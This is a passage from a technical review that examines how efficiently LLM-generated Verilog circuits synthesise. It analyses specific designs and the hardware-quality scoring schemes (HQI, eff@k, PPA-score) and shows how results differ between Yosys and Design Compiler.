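  SUB: r = a - b;
  LESS: r = (a < b);
endcase
```

Read literally, this is an adder, a subtractor and a comparator. One adder can do all three jobs, because subtracting b is the same as inverting its bits, adding them to a, and adding 1:

```verilog
wire        sub  = (op != ADD);
wire [32:0] sum  = {1'b0, a} + {1'b0, sub ? ~b : b} + sub;
wire        less = ~sum[32];
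```

The top bit of the sum is the carry. In unsigned subtraction, it is 0 exactly when a is less than b, so the comparison needs only one more gate. With 4-bit numbers, for example, 3 − 5 becomes 0011 + 1010 + 1 = 1110, and the carry is 0 because 3 is less than 5.

The engineers' area version uses this method and is 26% smaller than the original. Their delay version instead computes every possible result at once and selects one at the end, which cuts the delay by 26%.

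Synthesis tools can share arithmetic units, but only when the code fits certain patterns. According to *opt_share*, a manual page from YosysHQ, the company behind Yosys, one Yosys step merges operations that are never needed together if they are of the same type, share an input and feed the same selector. The step can merge an addition and a subtraction once Yosys has converted them to a common type. The ALU's comparison is harder to merge because its result also drives a separate output. Yosys also has a separate sharing command, described in YosysHQ's *share*, which considers only large units by default. According to the *Guide to HDL Coding Styles for Synthesis*, an older Synopsys manual, the Synopsys tool shares arithmetic only between mutually exclusive branches of the code. The delay version has no such branches because it computes all its results unconditionally.

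The area version saves area on shifts as well as adders. Three of the original ALU's six shift instructions use all 32 bits of `a` as the shift distance, and the other three use only the lowest five. The area version uses the five-bit shift for both kinds and checks the upper bits separately. A tool that merges identical operations can then merge these shifts, which it can't do in the original because their inputs differ.

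The area version also contains a mistake. Its code for one right shift, which should copy the sign bit into the empty positions, mixes signed and unsigned values in one expression. Verilog's rules make the whole expression unsigned, so a negative number shifted by 1 to 31 places gets zeros instead. A random 32-bit shift distance is below 32 only about once in 134 million tries, so a random test would almost certainly miss the mistake. Correcting it should add little area, because the circuit already needs the same shift for another instruction.

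### How to number the states

A state machine is a circuit that moves between a fixed set of states. One of RTLLM's looks for the bits 10011 in an incoming stream, with six states that record how much of the pattern has arrived. Binary encoding numbers the states with three bits. One-hot encoding uses six bits, one per state, of which exactly one is 1. The step from state 3 to state 4, when the next input is 1, could be written in either style:

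```verilog
// binary: 3 bits
3'd3: next = in ? 3'd4 : 3'd0;

// one-hot: 6 bits
next[4] = state[3] & in;
```

The binary circuit must check all three bits to recognise state 3, while the one-hot circuit checks only one. One-hot encoding therefore tends to be faster but needs more registers. Abdelatty and colleagues report a 17% reduction in delay from their one-hot version in one place and 23% in another. Their code also passes the output through an additional register, which contributes to the reduction. Their circuit signals a match two cycles later than the written specification requires. Pluto's testbenches allow such extra cycles, but a synthesis tool can't add them because it must preserve the circuit's behaviour in every cycle.

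Yosys can change the state encoding itself. According to YosysHQ's *FSM handling*, it looks for a register whose next value comes from a tree of selectors ending in constants or the old state, and which the rest of the circuit only compares with constants. Yosys can re-encode such a register as one-hot or binary, as described in YosysHQ's current help text. But the engineers' one-hot code has a separate equation for each bit instead of a tree of selectors, so Yosys wouldn't recognise it and would leave its encoding unchanged. EDACafe's *Finite-State Machine Synthesis* notes that some companies sell state-machine compilers separately because they need different algorithms from ordinary logic optimisation.

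The engineers' area version keeps the binary encoding and is 32% smaller than the original. Part of the reduction probably comes from two lines missing from the original. The three-bit encoding allows eight codes, and the original gives no next state for the two it doesn't use. In Verilog, the next-state signal then keeps its previous value, so synthesis has to add storage for it. The tool can't remove that storage unless it can prove that the circuit never reaches the unused codes. The area version gives every code a next state, so it doesn't need the storage.

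### How wide to make a counter

Another small circuit, from VerilogEval, holds an output at 1 for four clock cycles after a reset and then at 0. The original has five named states, one for each cycle and one for "done", which take three bits. The output has its own register, so the circuit stores four bits in total. The engineers' area version needs only three:

```verilog
reg [1:0] count;
always @(posedge clk)
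  if (reset) begin
    count  <= 0;
    enable <= 1;
  end else if (count < 3)
    count  <= count + 1;
  else
    enable <= 0;
```

Two bits can count only to 3, so the circuit also checks the output register. When the count is 3, an output of 1 means the circuit is in its fourth cycle, and an output of 0 means it is done. This version has 47% less area and uses 46% less power than the original.

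To make this change, a synthesis tool would have to detect that two registers hold overlapping information over a sequence of cycles. Re-encoding the states doesn't achieve it, because five states still need three bits in binary, and one-hot encoding raises that to five.

The engineers' delay version has a 3-bit counter that also stops at 3, so its top bit is always 0 after a reset. The tool normally keeps this bit too, because it could be 1 if the circuit hasn't been reset. Abdelatty and colleagues attribute this version's 37% shorter delay to a simpler comparison, but the comparison doesn't look simpler in the code. Checking whether a 3-bit number is below 3 takes at least as much logic as checking a 2-bit number. The 37% is relative to the original, which has five states, so the wider counter may not have made the circuit faster.

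Larger circuits contain the same kind of waste. Cheng and colleagues compared two versions of a circuit for CORDIC, a method of computing functions such as sines with shifts and additions. The engineer's version passed a 16-bit angle through several registers and worked out at the end which case applied. The model's planned version worked out the case early and stored a 3-bit label instead. Synthesis didn't remove the waste from the engineer's version, which had 164 sequential cells and a critical path of 22.2 ns, compared with 117 cells and 15.9 ns for the model's.

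Changing the tool's settings doesn't remove these differences either. Abdelatty and colleagues synthesised versions of three of Pluto's 114 circuits, a small sample, using several sequences of ABC commands, some aimed at reducing area and others at reducing delay. The settings traded area against delay in each version, but the way the code was written had a larger effect.

### Two verified multipliers

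The OpenCores references were not necessarily optimised, which makes them easy to beat. *FormalRTL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared generated circuits with versions optimised by engineers. Its system takes a C program that defines the correct behaviour and splits it into functions. GPT-5 writes a Verilog module for each function, and a formal tool checks whether the two match. If they differ, the tool returns a counterexample, and a language model repairs the code.

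They report areas and delays for two multipliers, one for ordinary 16-bit floating-point numbers and one for HiFloat8, an 8-bit format for AI chips.

| Multiplier | Version | Area (µm²) | Delay (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiFloat8 | Generated | 1,015 | 3.29 |
| | Engineer | 743 | 1.78 |
| 16-bit floating point | Generated | 1,629 | 3.54 |
| | Engineer | 1,343 | 2.50 |

The generated HiFloat8 multiplier is 37% larger and takes 85% longer. The 16-bit one is 21% larger and takes 42% longer. In both cases, the extra size brings no gain in speed. Li and colleagues report similar trends in other modules and say they put correctness ahead of efficiency. The structure of the C program may also contribute. If the hardware follows the program's functions one after another, it may do in sequence what an engineer would do in parallel.

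Cheng and colleagues got the opposite result with a HiFloat8 multiplier, which was 26% smaller and 10% faster than a human-written version. They confirmed with Formality that the two were equivalent. But an engineer had written the plan, and the model only translated it into Verilog. The two studies used different manufacturing processes, so their absolute figures aren't comparable. Still, the contrast suggests that a model can write efficient Verilog when someone else has decided how the circuit should work.

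Li and colleagues argue that a correct but inefficient circuit is still valuable because engineers get a working version early and can check every later optimisation against it. This argument works well for changes such as sharing an adder, where the new circuit gives the same outputs in the same cycles and an equivalence check is straightforward. It is weaker for a circuit like the MD5 one, where an engineer would have to plan the computation differently and replace most of the code. If the new plan also changed when the results arrive, the old circuit would be harder to use as a reference.

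## How large the gap is across models and benchmarks

The PID controller and the two verified multipliers show that a correct circuit can be wasteful, but they are too few to establish how common this is. Several research groups have therefore synthesised designs for whole benchmarks and reported a hardware score alongside the pass rate. The apparent size of the gap depends heavily on how they calculate that score.

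### The Hardware Quality Index

Fu and colleagues use a Hardware Quality Index (HQI) that runs from 0 to 100. A design that fails to parse, to synthesise or to pass its testbench gets 0. For every other design, they compare the area, the critical-path delay and the number of synthesis warnings with those of a reference design that has gone through the same tools:

$$\text{cost} = 0.5\,\frac{\text{area}}{\text{area}_{\text{ref}}} + 0.5\,\frac{\text{delay}}{\text{delay}_{\text{ref}}} + 0.1 \times (\text{excess warnings}), \qquad \text{HQI} = \min\!\left(\frac{100}{\text{cost}},\,100\right).$$

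A design that matches the reference has a cost of 1 and scores 100. A design with double the area and the same delay has a cost of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 and scores 66.7. Claude's PID controller, with 5.7 times the reference's area and almost the same delay, would score about 30 if it caused no extra warnings.

A design with half the reference's area and 1.5 times its delay also scores 100, because its area and delay terms add up to 1 (0.25 + 0.75), but it won't work on a chip that needs the reference's speed.

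The cap at 100 similarly hides cases where a model does better than the engineer. A design with half the area and half the delay of the reference gets the same 100 as a copy of it. The index also leaves out power. Warnings count for more than the factor of 0.1 suggests. Five extra warnings lower the score as much as doubling the area does, although some warnings concern code that doesn't affect the gates.

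### Thirty-two models on 202 tasks

Fu and colleagues used 202 tasks, 155 from VerilogEval and 47 from RTLLM. They report three averages, all of which give complex tasks more weight, up to 24 times as much as the simplest. Coverage is the share of tasks that a model solved at least once. Global HQI uses the best of the five attempts at each task, and Expected HQI uses the average attempt. The two HQI averages cover only the 176 tasks with a usable reference.

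These are nine of the 32 models, which Fu and colleagues queried in February and March 2026:

| Model | Coverage (%) | Global HQI | Expected HQI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 87.5 | 85.1 | 78.5 |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 84.5 | 81.3 | 77.5 |
| Claude-4.6-Opus | 81.4 | 78.0 | 74.3 |
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 68.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.7 | 62.8 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 59.4 | 58.8 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 49.3 | 46.6 | 24.5 |
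| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 40.9 | 39.6 | 28.6 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 22.3 | 18.1 | 9.4 |

The best-of-five pass rate was 7.5 points higher than Global HQI on average. The difference was largest for Gemini-2.0-Flash, at 14.9 points, and GPT-4.1, at 13.9. GPT-5.4-Pro rose from ninth by pass rate to second by Global HQI, while GPT-4.1 fell from 14th to 17th. Fu and colleagues conclude that pass rates overstate how ready the designs are for hardware.

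### Where the 7.5 points come from

Much of the gap between pass rate and Global HQI seems to come from how tasks are weighted, not from poor hardware. The pass rate apparently counts every task equally, while coverage gives complex tasks more weight, and neither depends on area or delay. GPT-4.1 passed about 76.7% of the tasks, but its coverage was only 66.7% because it did worse on the complex ones. That accounts for 10 of the 13.9 points between its pass rate and its Global HQI. Gemini-2.0-Flash had a pass rate of about 54.5%, coverage of 40.9% and a Global HQI of 39.6, so weighting accounts for 13.6 of its 14.9 points.

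Across all 32 models, coverage exceeds Global HQI by only about 1.2 points on average. This gap doesn't measure hardware quality alone, because coverage includes the 26 tasks that have no usable reference, while HQI excludes them. HQI is higher than coverage for 11 models, which would be impossible if both averages covered the same tasks, since no design scores more than 100.

The weighting also explains part, but not all, of the change in ranks. By coverage, which involves no hardware measurement, GPT-5.4-Pro is already second and GPT-4.1 is 15th. But when Fu and colleagues gave every task the same weight in the HQI average, no model moved by more than three places, so GPT-5.4-Pro would still be fifth or higher. The rest of its rise from ninth comes from better hardware, from leaving out the 26 tasks, or from both. Near the top, five models score between 80.5 and 85.1, so a small difference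 can move a model several places.

Other details of an evaluation can change ranks just as much. When Bhadra raised the limit on each answer from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens (word fragments), one of seven models rose from fifth place to first. It solved 43 of 60 tasks instead of 28, because it had often reached the lower limit before completing its code. The second run was eight days later and used a revised program for reading the answers, so the limit may not be the only cause.

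The difference between a model's best and average attempts is larger than most of these effects. It ranges from 3.7 points for Claude-4.6-Opus to 22.1 for GPT-5-Mini. Failed attempts count as 0 in Expected HQI, so the difference reflects unreliability as well as inefficient designs. It matters most in automated design flows, where the next program may use the first answer it gets.

### Pluto's efficiency score

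Abdelatty and colleagues compare generated designs with stronger references, the versions that Pluto's engineers optimised separately for area, delay and power. If $R$ is the best known area for one of the 114 problems and $\hat R$ is the area of a generated design, its area efficiency is

$$e = \frac{\max(0,\;T-\hat R)}{T-R},$$

where $T$ is the area beyond which a design counts as inefficient. Delay and power have scores of the same form, and a design that fails its testbench gets 0.

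If the expert's circuit measures 100 square micrometres and the threshold is 200, a generated circuit of 130 scores 70/100 = 0.7. With a threshold of 150, the same circuit would score 20/50 = 0.4. An efficiency of 70% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a circuit is 30% too large, because the score depends on someone's judgement of what size is unacceptable.

The benchmark's main score, eff@k, is the expected efficiency of the best of k designs. To estimate it for one problem, generate n designs and sort their scores from lowest to highest, so that $e_{(r)}$ is the r-th lowest. Then

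$$\text{eff@}k = \sum_{r=k}^{n} \frac{\binom{r-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\; e_{(r)}.$$

The fraction is the probability that the r-th lowest score is the highest among k designs drawn at random. For example, suppose a model writes five designs, of which two fail and three score 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. Eff@1 is simply the average, 0.42. Eff@2 is

$$\frac{1\times 0 + 2\times 0.4 + 3\times 0.7 + 4\times 1.0}{10} = 0.69.$$

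The benchmark then averages these values over all its problems.

### Separating failure from inefficiency

In the example, eff@1 is low partly because two of the five designs don't work. The other three pass, so pass@1 is 0.6. Dividing the eff@1 of 0.42 by 0.6 gives 0.7, the average efficiency of the three working designs. The same division works for a whole benchmark if every problem has the same number of attempts.

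Abdelatty and colleagues report that the best model scored 78.3% on pass@1 but only 63.8% on eff@1 for area. Of the 36.2 points missing from a perfect area score, 21.7 come from designs that failed and 14.5 from designs that worked but were inefficient. The working designs averaged about 81% area efficiency.

This result comes from DeepSeek-Coder-33B on a task that gave it a working but inefficient circuit to improve. On Pluto's other task, the model starts from an English specification. The two tasks give rather different pictures:

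| Task | Model | pass@1 (%) | Area eff@1 (%) | Efficiency of working designs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve a circuit | DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 78.3 | 63.8 | 81 |
| Improve a circuit | DeepSeek-Chat | 61.2 | 58.6 | 96 |
| Write from a specification | DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 25.7 | 23.1 | 90 |
| Write from a specification | DeepSeek-Chat | 55.7 | 54.5 | 98 |

A model can score well on pass@1 in the first task by returning the original circuit almost unchanged. Abdelatty and colleagues observed that some models mainly rephrased the code instead of improving it. If DeepSeek-Coder-33B did this often, that would explain both its high pass rate and the low efficiency of its working designs. Its much lower pass rate when it starts from a specification fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

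Abdelatty and colleagues attribute the smaller gap on the specification task to its difficulty, since more failures lower both scores. But dividing by the pass rate removes this effect, and DeepSeek-Chat's working designs still score 98%. The gap may also be smaller because the specifications the model can solve describe simple circuits, which leave little room for inefficiency.

On the first task, the gap nearly closes with ten attempts. DeepSeek-Coder-33B's eff@10 is 94.2% for area, 96.0% for delay and 92.7% for power. But eff@k uses the best design for each measure separately, so the three figures may come from different circuits. A single circuit usually can't match all three expert versions, because each does well on one measure at the expense of the others.

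The models that Abdelatty and colleagues tested are all well behind those of late 2026, so the percentages are out of date. But any score that gives failed designs a zero mixes failures with inefficient designs, so the two still need to be separated.

### One circuit, four scores

TuRTLe, the framework by Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, scores area, delay and power separately. It divides each measurement by the reference design's and subtracts the result from 2, with a minimum score of 0. The PPA-score is the average of the three, as a percentage. A copy of the reference gets 100, and the theoretical maximum, for a circuit with zero area, delay and power, is 200.

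Bhadra divides the reference's area, delay and power by the generated design's and takes the geometric mean of the three ratios, which is the cube root of their product. Bhadra caps the result at 1.5, which earns 100 points, so a copy of the reference gets 66.7. *VeriAgent* (2026), which describes a team of AI agents that write Verilog, multiplies the three measures and divides the reference's product by the design's, with no upper limit.

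The table applies all four formulas to the same designs. Any measure that a row doesn't mention equals the reference's, and none of the designs has extra warnings.

| Design compared with the reference | Fu and colleagues | Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues | Bhadra | *VeriAgent* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 100 | 100 | 66.7 | 1 |
| Twice the area | 66.7 | 66.7 | 52.9 | 0.5 |
| Half the area, 1.5 times the delay | 100 | 100 | 73.4 | 1.33 |
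| A tenth of the area, twice the delay and power | 95.2 | 63.3 | 90.5 | 2.5 |
| Claude's PID controller | 30.1 | 33.9 | 26.0 | 0.06 |

The fourth row is Bhadra's example of a weakness in the geometric mean. The design is twice as slow as the reference and uses twice as much power, but its tiny area makes up for both. The PPA-score avoids this because no measure can contribute more than 2, however small it gets.

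Another weakness of the PPA-score is that a working circuit with at least twice the reference's area gets 0 for area, the same as a circuit that doesn't work. The PID controller's score of 33.9 comes entirely from its delay.

Averaging *VeriAgent*'s ratio gives misleading results. A design that halves all three of its reference's measures scores 8, and one that doubles them scores 1/8. The average is about 4, although the first design is better than its reference by the same factor that the second is worse.

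Three measures also aren't necessarily independent of each other. In Bhadra's 60 reference designs, area and estimated power have a correlation of about 0.90, because the power estimate doesn't use actual switching activity. A formula that includes both therefore counts area nearly twice.

### TuRTLe's results and leaderboard

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues tested forty open models, generating five designs per problem with each. When the models wrote circuits from specifications, an average of 76.36% of the designs compiled and 42.37% passed their testbenches. The averages hardly dropped further at synthesis or in the comparison with the references, so by this score most of the loss comes from circuits that don't work.

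Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues suggest that the models mostly solved the simplest problems, which cause few difficulties later. They expect larger drops once models can solve harder ones. Designs that beat their references also offset designs that fall short in the PPA-score, so an average close to the reference can include some very inefficient circuits.

They describe one such case, a VerilogEval problem that asks for the number of 1s in a 256-bit input. Several models wrote a loop like this:

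```verilog
for (i = 0; i < 256; i = i + 1)
  if (in[i]) count = count + 1;
```

The reference adds each bit directly:

```verilog
for (i = 0; i < 256; i = i + 1)
  count = count + in[i];
```

Both loops give the same count, because adding a 0 changes nothing. But synthesis turns each "if" into a selector that chooses between the old count and the new one, which adds 256 selectors to a circuit that otherwise contains only adders. The versions with the "if" had much worse area, delay and power than the reference.

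The *TuRTLe Model Leaderboard*, run by the HPAI group at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, uses the PPA-score as the final score for each benchmark. Failures count as 0, so a model can reach the same score by writing a few excellent circuits or many mediocre ones. The leaderboard also shows pass rates, so readers can tell these cases apart.

The leaderboard weights benchmarks by their number of tasks when it combines them. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues report in the project's README that they added NotSoTiny in February 2026 to test whether models can complete a missing module. NotSoTiny has 1,114 tasks, while the two older benchmarks for this skill have 156 and 17, so it would carry about 87% of the weight in the combined score. Ghorab and colleagues have since published a newer version of NotSoTiny, labelled 26-07, so scores from different dates may refer to different tasks.

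### References that are easy to beat

HQI and the PPA-score treat the benchmark's reference as the standard, but the references in VerilogEval and RTLLM are not the most efficient circuits for their tasks. Abdelatty and colleagues measured how far Pluto's engineers improved on them:

| Source of the reference | Area reduction | Delay reduction | Power reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTLLM | 18.75% | 22.75% | 20.43% |
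| VerilogEval | 10.46% | 10.33% | 13.61% |

Each column comes from a separate set of circuits, so the engineers didn't achieve all three reductions at once. Still, a design that matches an average RTLLM reference is about 23% larger than the experts' smallest version. Its HQI would be about 90 instead of 100 if the reference were as small as the experts' version and had the same delay as the design.

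Automated rewriting shows similar room for improvement. *PRISM* (2026), which describes a system that synthesises Verilog rewritten by a language model, reports improvements on many of RTLLM's references. For example, the delay of a buffer between two clocks fell from 0.72 to 0.25 ns, and the power of the ALU fell from 1.1 to 0.67 mW. Even GPT-4 on its own beat the references on average, by 3% in timing and 8% in area and power. Beating an RTLLM reference is therefore weak evidence of expert design.

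Some references are also faulty. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found problems in six references from VerilogEval and six from RTLLM, which they repaired or removed. The six from VerilogEval were state machines with the same fault as RTLLM's 10011 detector: they define no next state for some state codes. If such a fault isn't fixed, it adds storage that makes the reference larger than it should be, and generated designs look better by comparison.

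Cheng and colleagues describe their human-written circuits only as references run through the same tools, not as the best that people can do. They also report area and delay separately and treat the area-delay product as a supplement. This is a more cautious way to read any of these comparisons. Because the baselines differ, a score of 85 against VerilogEval and RTLLM references can't be compared with a score of 64 against Pluto's experts, and the two scores also use different formulas.

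### Averages over solved tasks

Some researchers leave failed designs out of the hardware average instead of scoring them as zero. The average then no longer mixes failure with inefficiency, but each model is judged on a different set of tasks.

Suppose a benchmark has two small tasks and one large one, and the score is area times delay times power, where lower is better. One model solves only the small tasks and scores 1 on each. Another solves all three, scoring 0.9 on each small task and 10 on the large one. The second model does better on every task, but its average score over the tasks it solved is 3.9, while the first model's is 1.

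In *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs*, Kong, Abdelwahab and colleagues (2026) point out this effect in their own results. Their system, VeriRefine, turns a specification into a checked description of each signal before it writes any Verilog. They compared it with VerilogCoder, an earlier system of AI agents, and with direct generation, in which the model writes the Verilog in a single step. All three methods used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on RTLLM's 50 tasks.

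| Method | Passed the testbench | Also synthesised | Average product (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct generation | 32 | 30 | 2.76 |
| VerilogCoder | 45 | 43 | 5.05 |
| VeriRefine | 47 | 45 | 4.05 |

Direct generation has the lowest average, but that average covers only the 30 designs it completed. Kong and colleagues attribute the result to an easier mix of tasks, not to better hardware. They consider the comparison between VeriRefine and VerilogCoder more informative because the two completed nearly the same number of tasks. In that comparison, VeriRefine's average is about 20% lower. On VerilogEval, the two are nearly equal.

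Even this comparison isn't exact, since the two sets of tasks overlap but aren't identical. The average also uses absolute products, so a few large circuits can outweigh all the small ones, and adding one more can change the result considerably. Dividing each product by the reference's would correct for size, but not for difficulty if models tend to write less efficient circuits for harder tasks.

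A fairer comparison would use only the tasks that both methods solved and report the pass rates separately. The circuits being compared would then do the same jobs. However, the shared tasks will usually be the easier ones, so the comparison can't show how either method performs on the hard ones.

Designs that pass their testbenches can almost always be synthesised. Kong and colleagues found that 1,002 of 1,020 passing designs could be synthesised across the two benchmarks and all the methods, including some runs with GPT-4-turbo. The rate for a single method never fell below 93.8%. Some of the 18 failures may be due to the benchmark, since one RTLLM task requires a clock generator that cannot be synthesised, as Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues note. Adding a check that designs synthesise therefore changes a benchmark's results very little, and any large gap has to come from area, delay and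 power.

### Counting resources on programmable chips

Instead of custom gates, an FPGA has thousands of lookup tables (LUTs), small memories that can each implement any logic function of a few inputs, along with ready-made blocks for arithmetic and storage. *ResBench* (Guo and Zhao, 2025) measured how many LUTs generated circuits need. Nine models wrote 15 designs for each of 56 problems, and the score for a problem was the lowest LUT count among the designs that worked.

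One problem is to compute (a + b)² − (a − b)². A design by Qwen-2.5 computes the expression as written and uses 213 LUTs. GPT-4 first simplified it to 4ab, and its design uses no LUTs. Most of the reduction comes from the algebra, because the squares cancel and leave one multiplication. Multiplying by 4 requires no extra logic, since it only shifts the bits two places left.

GPT-4's circuit uses no LUTs, but it does use a DSP, one of the chip's ready-made arithmetic blocks. A chip has a limited number of DSPs, and if its other circuits need all of them, the version with 213 LUTs might be the only one that fits. A score based on LUTs alone always rates the DSP version as better.

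A very low LUT count can also be a warning sign. For the Fibonacci problem, GPT-4o's best circuit uses one LUT, while the best circuits from four other models use 56 each. GPT-4o's circuit may do the arithmetic in DSP blocks, or it may leave out something that the testbench doesn't check. The LUT count alone doesn't show which, and taking the lowest of 15 counts makes either kind of circuit more likely to be chosen as the best.

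The models' LUT counts differed widely on some problems and not at all on others. For a compound-interest calculator, the models' best designs ranged from 9,247 LUTs for Qwen-Max to 52,950 for Llama 3.1 and Codestral. Guo and Zhao list results for 28 of the 56 problems and omit the rest because the LUT counts were identical. GPT-o1-mini had or shared the lowest count on 19 problems, more than any other model, though this tally treats saving one LUT the same as saving 40,000.

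ResBench has no reference designs, so it can be used to compare models with each other but not with an expert. All nine models are from 2024 or earlier.

### Small and familiar circuits

Most of these results come from very small circuits. Ghorab and colleagues calculated that reference solutions average about 17 lines of code in VerilogEval and 38 in RTLLM, compared with 118 in NotSoTiny and 192 in RealBench, which uses larger open-source designs. According to *EvolVE*, ordinary synthesis tools can easily optimise modules as small as RTLLM's by themselves. If so, careless and careful code will often become similar gates, and a benchmark of such modules will show a small gap whatever the model's skill.

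Models may also have seen the benchmarks' reference code in training. Ghorab and colleagues tested this by measuring the probability that each of 11 models from 2024 assigned to the least predictable parts of that code. The probabilities were higher for RTLLM than for NotSoTiny, which suggests that the models had seen more of the RTLLM code. A model that reproduces a reference from memory matches its area and delay exactly and gets an HQI of 100. As Fu and colleagues acknowledge, their index can't distinguish a memorized design from a good new one.

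Larger tasks would be a better test, but failed designs are again a problem. *Bench4HLS* (2026) tests high-level synthesis, in which a model writes a program in a C-like language and a tool converts it into a circuit. GPT-5's designs came close to the references on the smaller problems, though some designs were significantly worse. On the largest problems, most models struggled to produce anything that could be synthesised, so there were few circuits to compare.

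## Area and cell count depend on the synthesis tool

Every area and delay in these scores comes from a synthesis tool, and another tool can give different figures for the same Verilog. Abdollahi, Kamal and Pedram stress in *Unified LLM Model for Power, Performance, and Area Prediction from Hardware Code* that power, performance and area depend on both the code and the synthesis conditions. Their system predicts all three measures from the Verilog in about 0.12 seconds, without running synthesis. The user has to specify one of two manufacturing processes and whether synthesis will aim for a small area or a short delay, so each design has four correct answers. Even a perfect prediction would only match the synthesis tool's figures, which are themselves a proxy for those of the finished chip.

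Most of the research uses Yosys, while chip companies rely on commercial tools such as Design Compiler. A rewrite that saves area only in Yosys does not help a company that uses Design Compiler.

### Waste that synthesis removes

The paper behind the RTL-OPT benchmark, *A New Benchmark for the Appropriate Evaluation of RTL Code Optimization*, gives an example of waste that a good tool removes by itself. In simplified form:

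```verilog
// wasteful version
s1 = a + b;
t1 = s1 + 0;
t2 = s1 * 1;
s2 = t1 + t2;

// direct version
s1 = a + b;
s2 = s1 * 2;
```

Read literally, the wasteful version needs three adders and a multiplier. But adding 0 or multiplying by 1 changes nothing, so the tool can replace both t1 and t2 with s1, which leaves s2 = s1 + s1. This adder receives the same bit twice at every position. If $x_i$ is bit $i$ of s1 and $c_i$ is the carry into that position, then

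$$\text{sum}_i = x_i \oplus x_i \oplus c_i = c_i, \qquad c_{i+1} = x_i.$$

Each output bit is therefore the input bit from one position lower, which is a left shift and needs only wires. Multiplying by 2 in the direct version is the same shift, so both versions end up as a single adder that computes a + b. A language model that rewrites the first version as the second makes the code clearer but doesn't reduce the amount of hardware.

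Synthesis tools differ in how much needless complexity they can remove. Xu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Rethinking LLM-Based RTL Code Optimization Via Timing Logic Metamorphosis*, made ordinary Verilog more complicated without changing what it does, then synthesised both versions with Yosys. If Yosys had removed all the added complexity, both versions would have had the same number of cells.

| What they complicated | Test circuits | Cells compared with the original code |
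|---|---|---|
| Logical expressions | 54 | 3.25 times |
| Data paths and selectors | 27 | 1.80 times |
| State machines | 40 | 7.33 times |
| Clock domains | 32 | 2.50 times |

For the data paths, they wrapped working code in always-true conditions and put meaningless logic in the branch that never runs. A tool can delete that branch only if it can prove the condition always holds. For the state machines, they split one state into several. Synthesis normally keeps the registers the code describes, so the extra states remain, along with the logic that steps through them.

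These ratios show how a benchmark can overstate the benefit of a rewriting system. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, brought the complicated logical expressions back to the original cell count. In Yosys, that looks like a saving of more than two-thirds compared with the complicated code, but it only removes complexity that someone added for the test. Nobody writes Verilog this way on purpose, so the ratios don't measure how many extra cells ordinary careless code produces.

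### Forty-three pairs of circuits

RTLRewriter, a system that Yao and colleagues presented in 2024, uses a language model to make Verilog more efficient. Its benchmark, which later rewriting systems have also used, pairs each inefficient circuit with a version improved by a person. RTL-OPT synthesised the pairs again with different tools. Of the 54 pairs, 43 synthesised successfully, and most of the others had syntax errors.

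They used Yosys and two modes of Design Compiler, the ordinary compile and the stronger compile_ultra. The Design Compiler results below are for a 1 ns clock. A much faster clock gave slightly fewer improvements.

| The human-improved version was | Yosys | compile | compile_ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 24 | 16 | 13 |
| Better on one measure, worse on another | not assessed | 7 | 1 |
| The same | 13 | 13 | 21 |
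| Worse | 6 | 7 | 8 |

More than half of the improvements look real with Yosys, but fewer than a third do with compile_ultra. In 21 pairs, the two versions come out the same with compile_ultra. The developers conclude that strong commercial synthesis removes contrived inefficiencies, while Yosys often exaggerates them.

The comparison between the two Design Compiler modes supports this conclusion best, because both use the same criteria. The number of ties rises from 13 under compile to 21 under compile_ultra. The comparison with Yosys is weaker, since the developers judged the Yosys results by cell count alone and the Design Compiler results by area, power and timing. A version with fewer cells but a longer delay counts as better under Yosys and as a trade-off under Design Compiler. The seven trade-offs under compile could therefore explain most of the drop in better versions, from 24 under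 Yosys to 16 under compile. The number of ties is the same under both.

The developers also re-tested designs rewritten by language models. The table shows how many were better than the inefficient original:

| Rewritten by | Designs | Yosys | compile | compile_ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 13 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| RTLRewriter | 12 | 8 | 5 | 3 |

The decline looks similar but seems to have a different cause. Under compile_ultra, four of GPT-4's designs and three of RTLRewriter's tie with the original, the same numbers as under Yosys, so the stronger tool didn't turn more of the rewrites into the same circuit. Instead, four of GPT-4's designs and six of RTLRewriter's became trade-offs, better on one measure and worse on another, and a cell count alone doesn't show the loss. Each row has only 12 or 13 designs, so a few circuits can change the result, but the choice of measure appears to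 matter here at least as much as the choice of tool.

RTL-OPT's own 36 pairs have more realistic inefficiencies, such as registers wider than the data they hold. According to the summary, the improved version was better in 35 pairs with compile_ultra and in 33 with Yosys. In the detailed results for compile_ultra, 31 improved versions were better on at least one of area, power and timing and worse on none, four were better on some and worse on others, and one was unchanged. In the Yosys results, 24 had fewer cells, three had the same number, seven had more, and two pairs lack complete figures. The summary's 33 seems to include the seven with more cells and the two incomplete pairs.

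Yosys can therefore hide a real improvement as well as exaggerate a false one. For a circuit that adds or subtracts two numbers, the engineers' version reduced the area from 183 to 130 square micrometres in Design Compiler but increased it from 164 to 203 in Yosys. A search guided by Yosys would have rejected this version, even though it is 29% smaller in Design Compiler.

### Fewer cells in a larger circuit

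Cell count is popular because Yosys prints it immediately, without any timing set-up. But cells differ greatly in size. A register takes up several times the area of a simple gate, and many libraries offer a full adder as one large cell that could otherwise be built from five small gates.

The Genus results of Susan and colleagues include several circuits for which cell count points the wrong way:

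| Circuit | Version | Cells | Area (µm²) | Area per cell (µm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wishbone RAM | Reference | 3,663 | 14,331 | 3.9 |
| | Claude | 3,058 | 17,190 | 5.6 |
| Schoolbook multiplier | Reference | 3,025 | 7,385 | 2.4 |
| | Claude | 1,969 | 10,184 | 5.2 |
| | OriGen | 2,842 | 11,128 | 3.9 |

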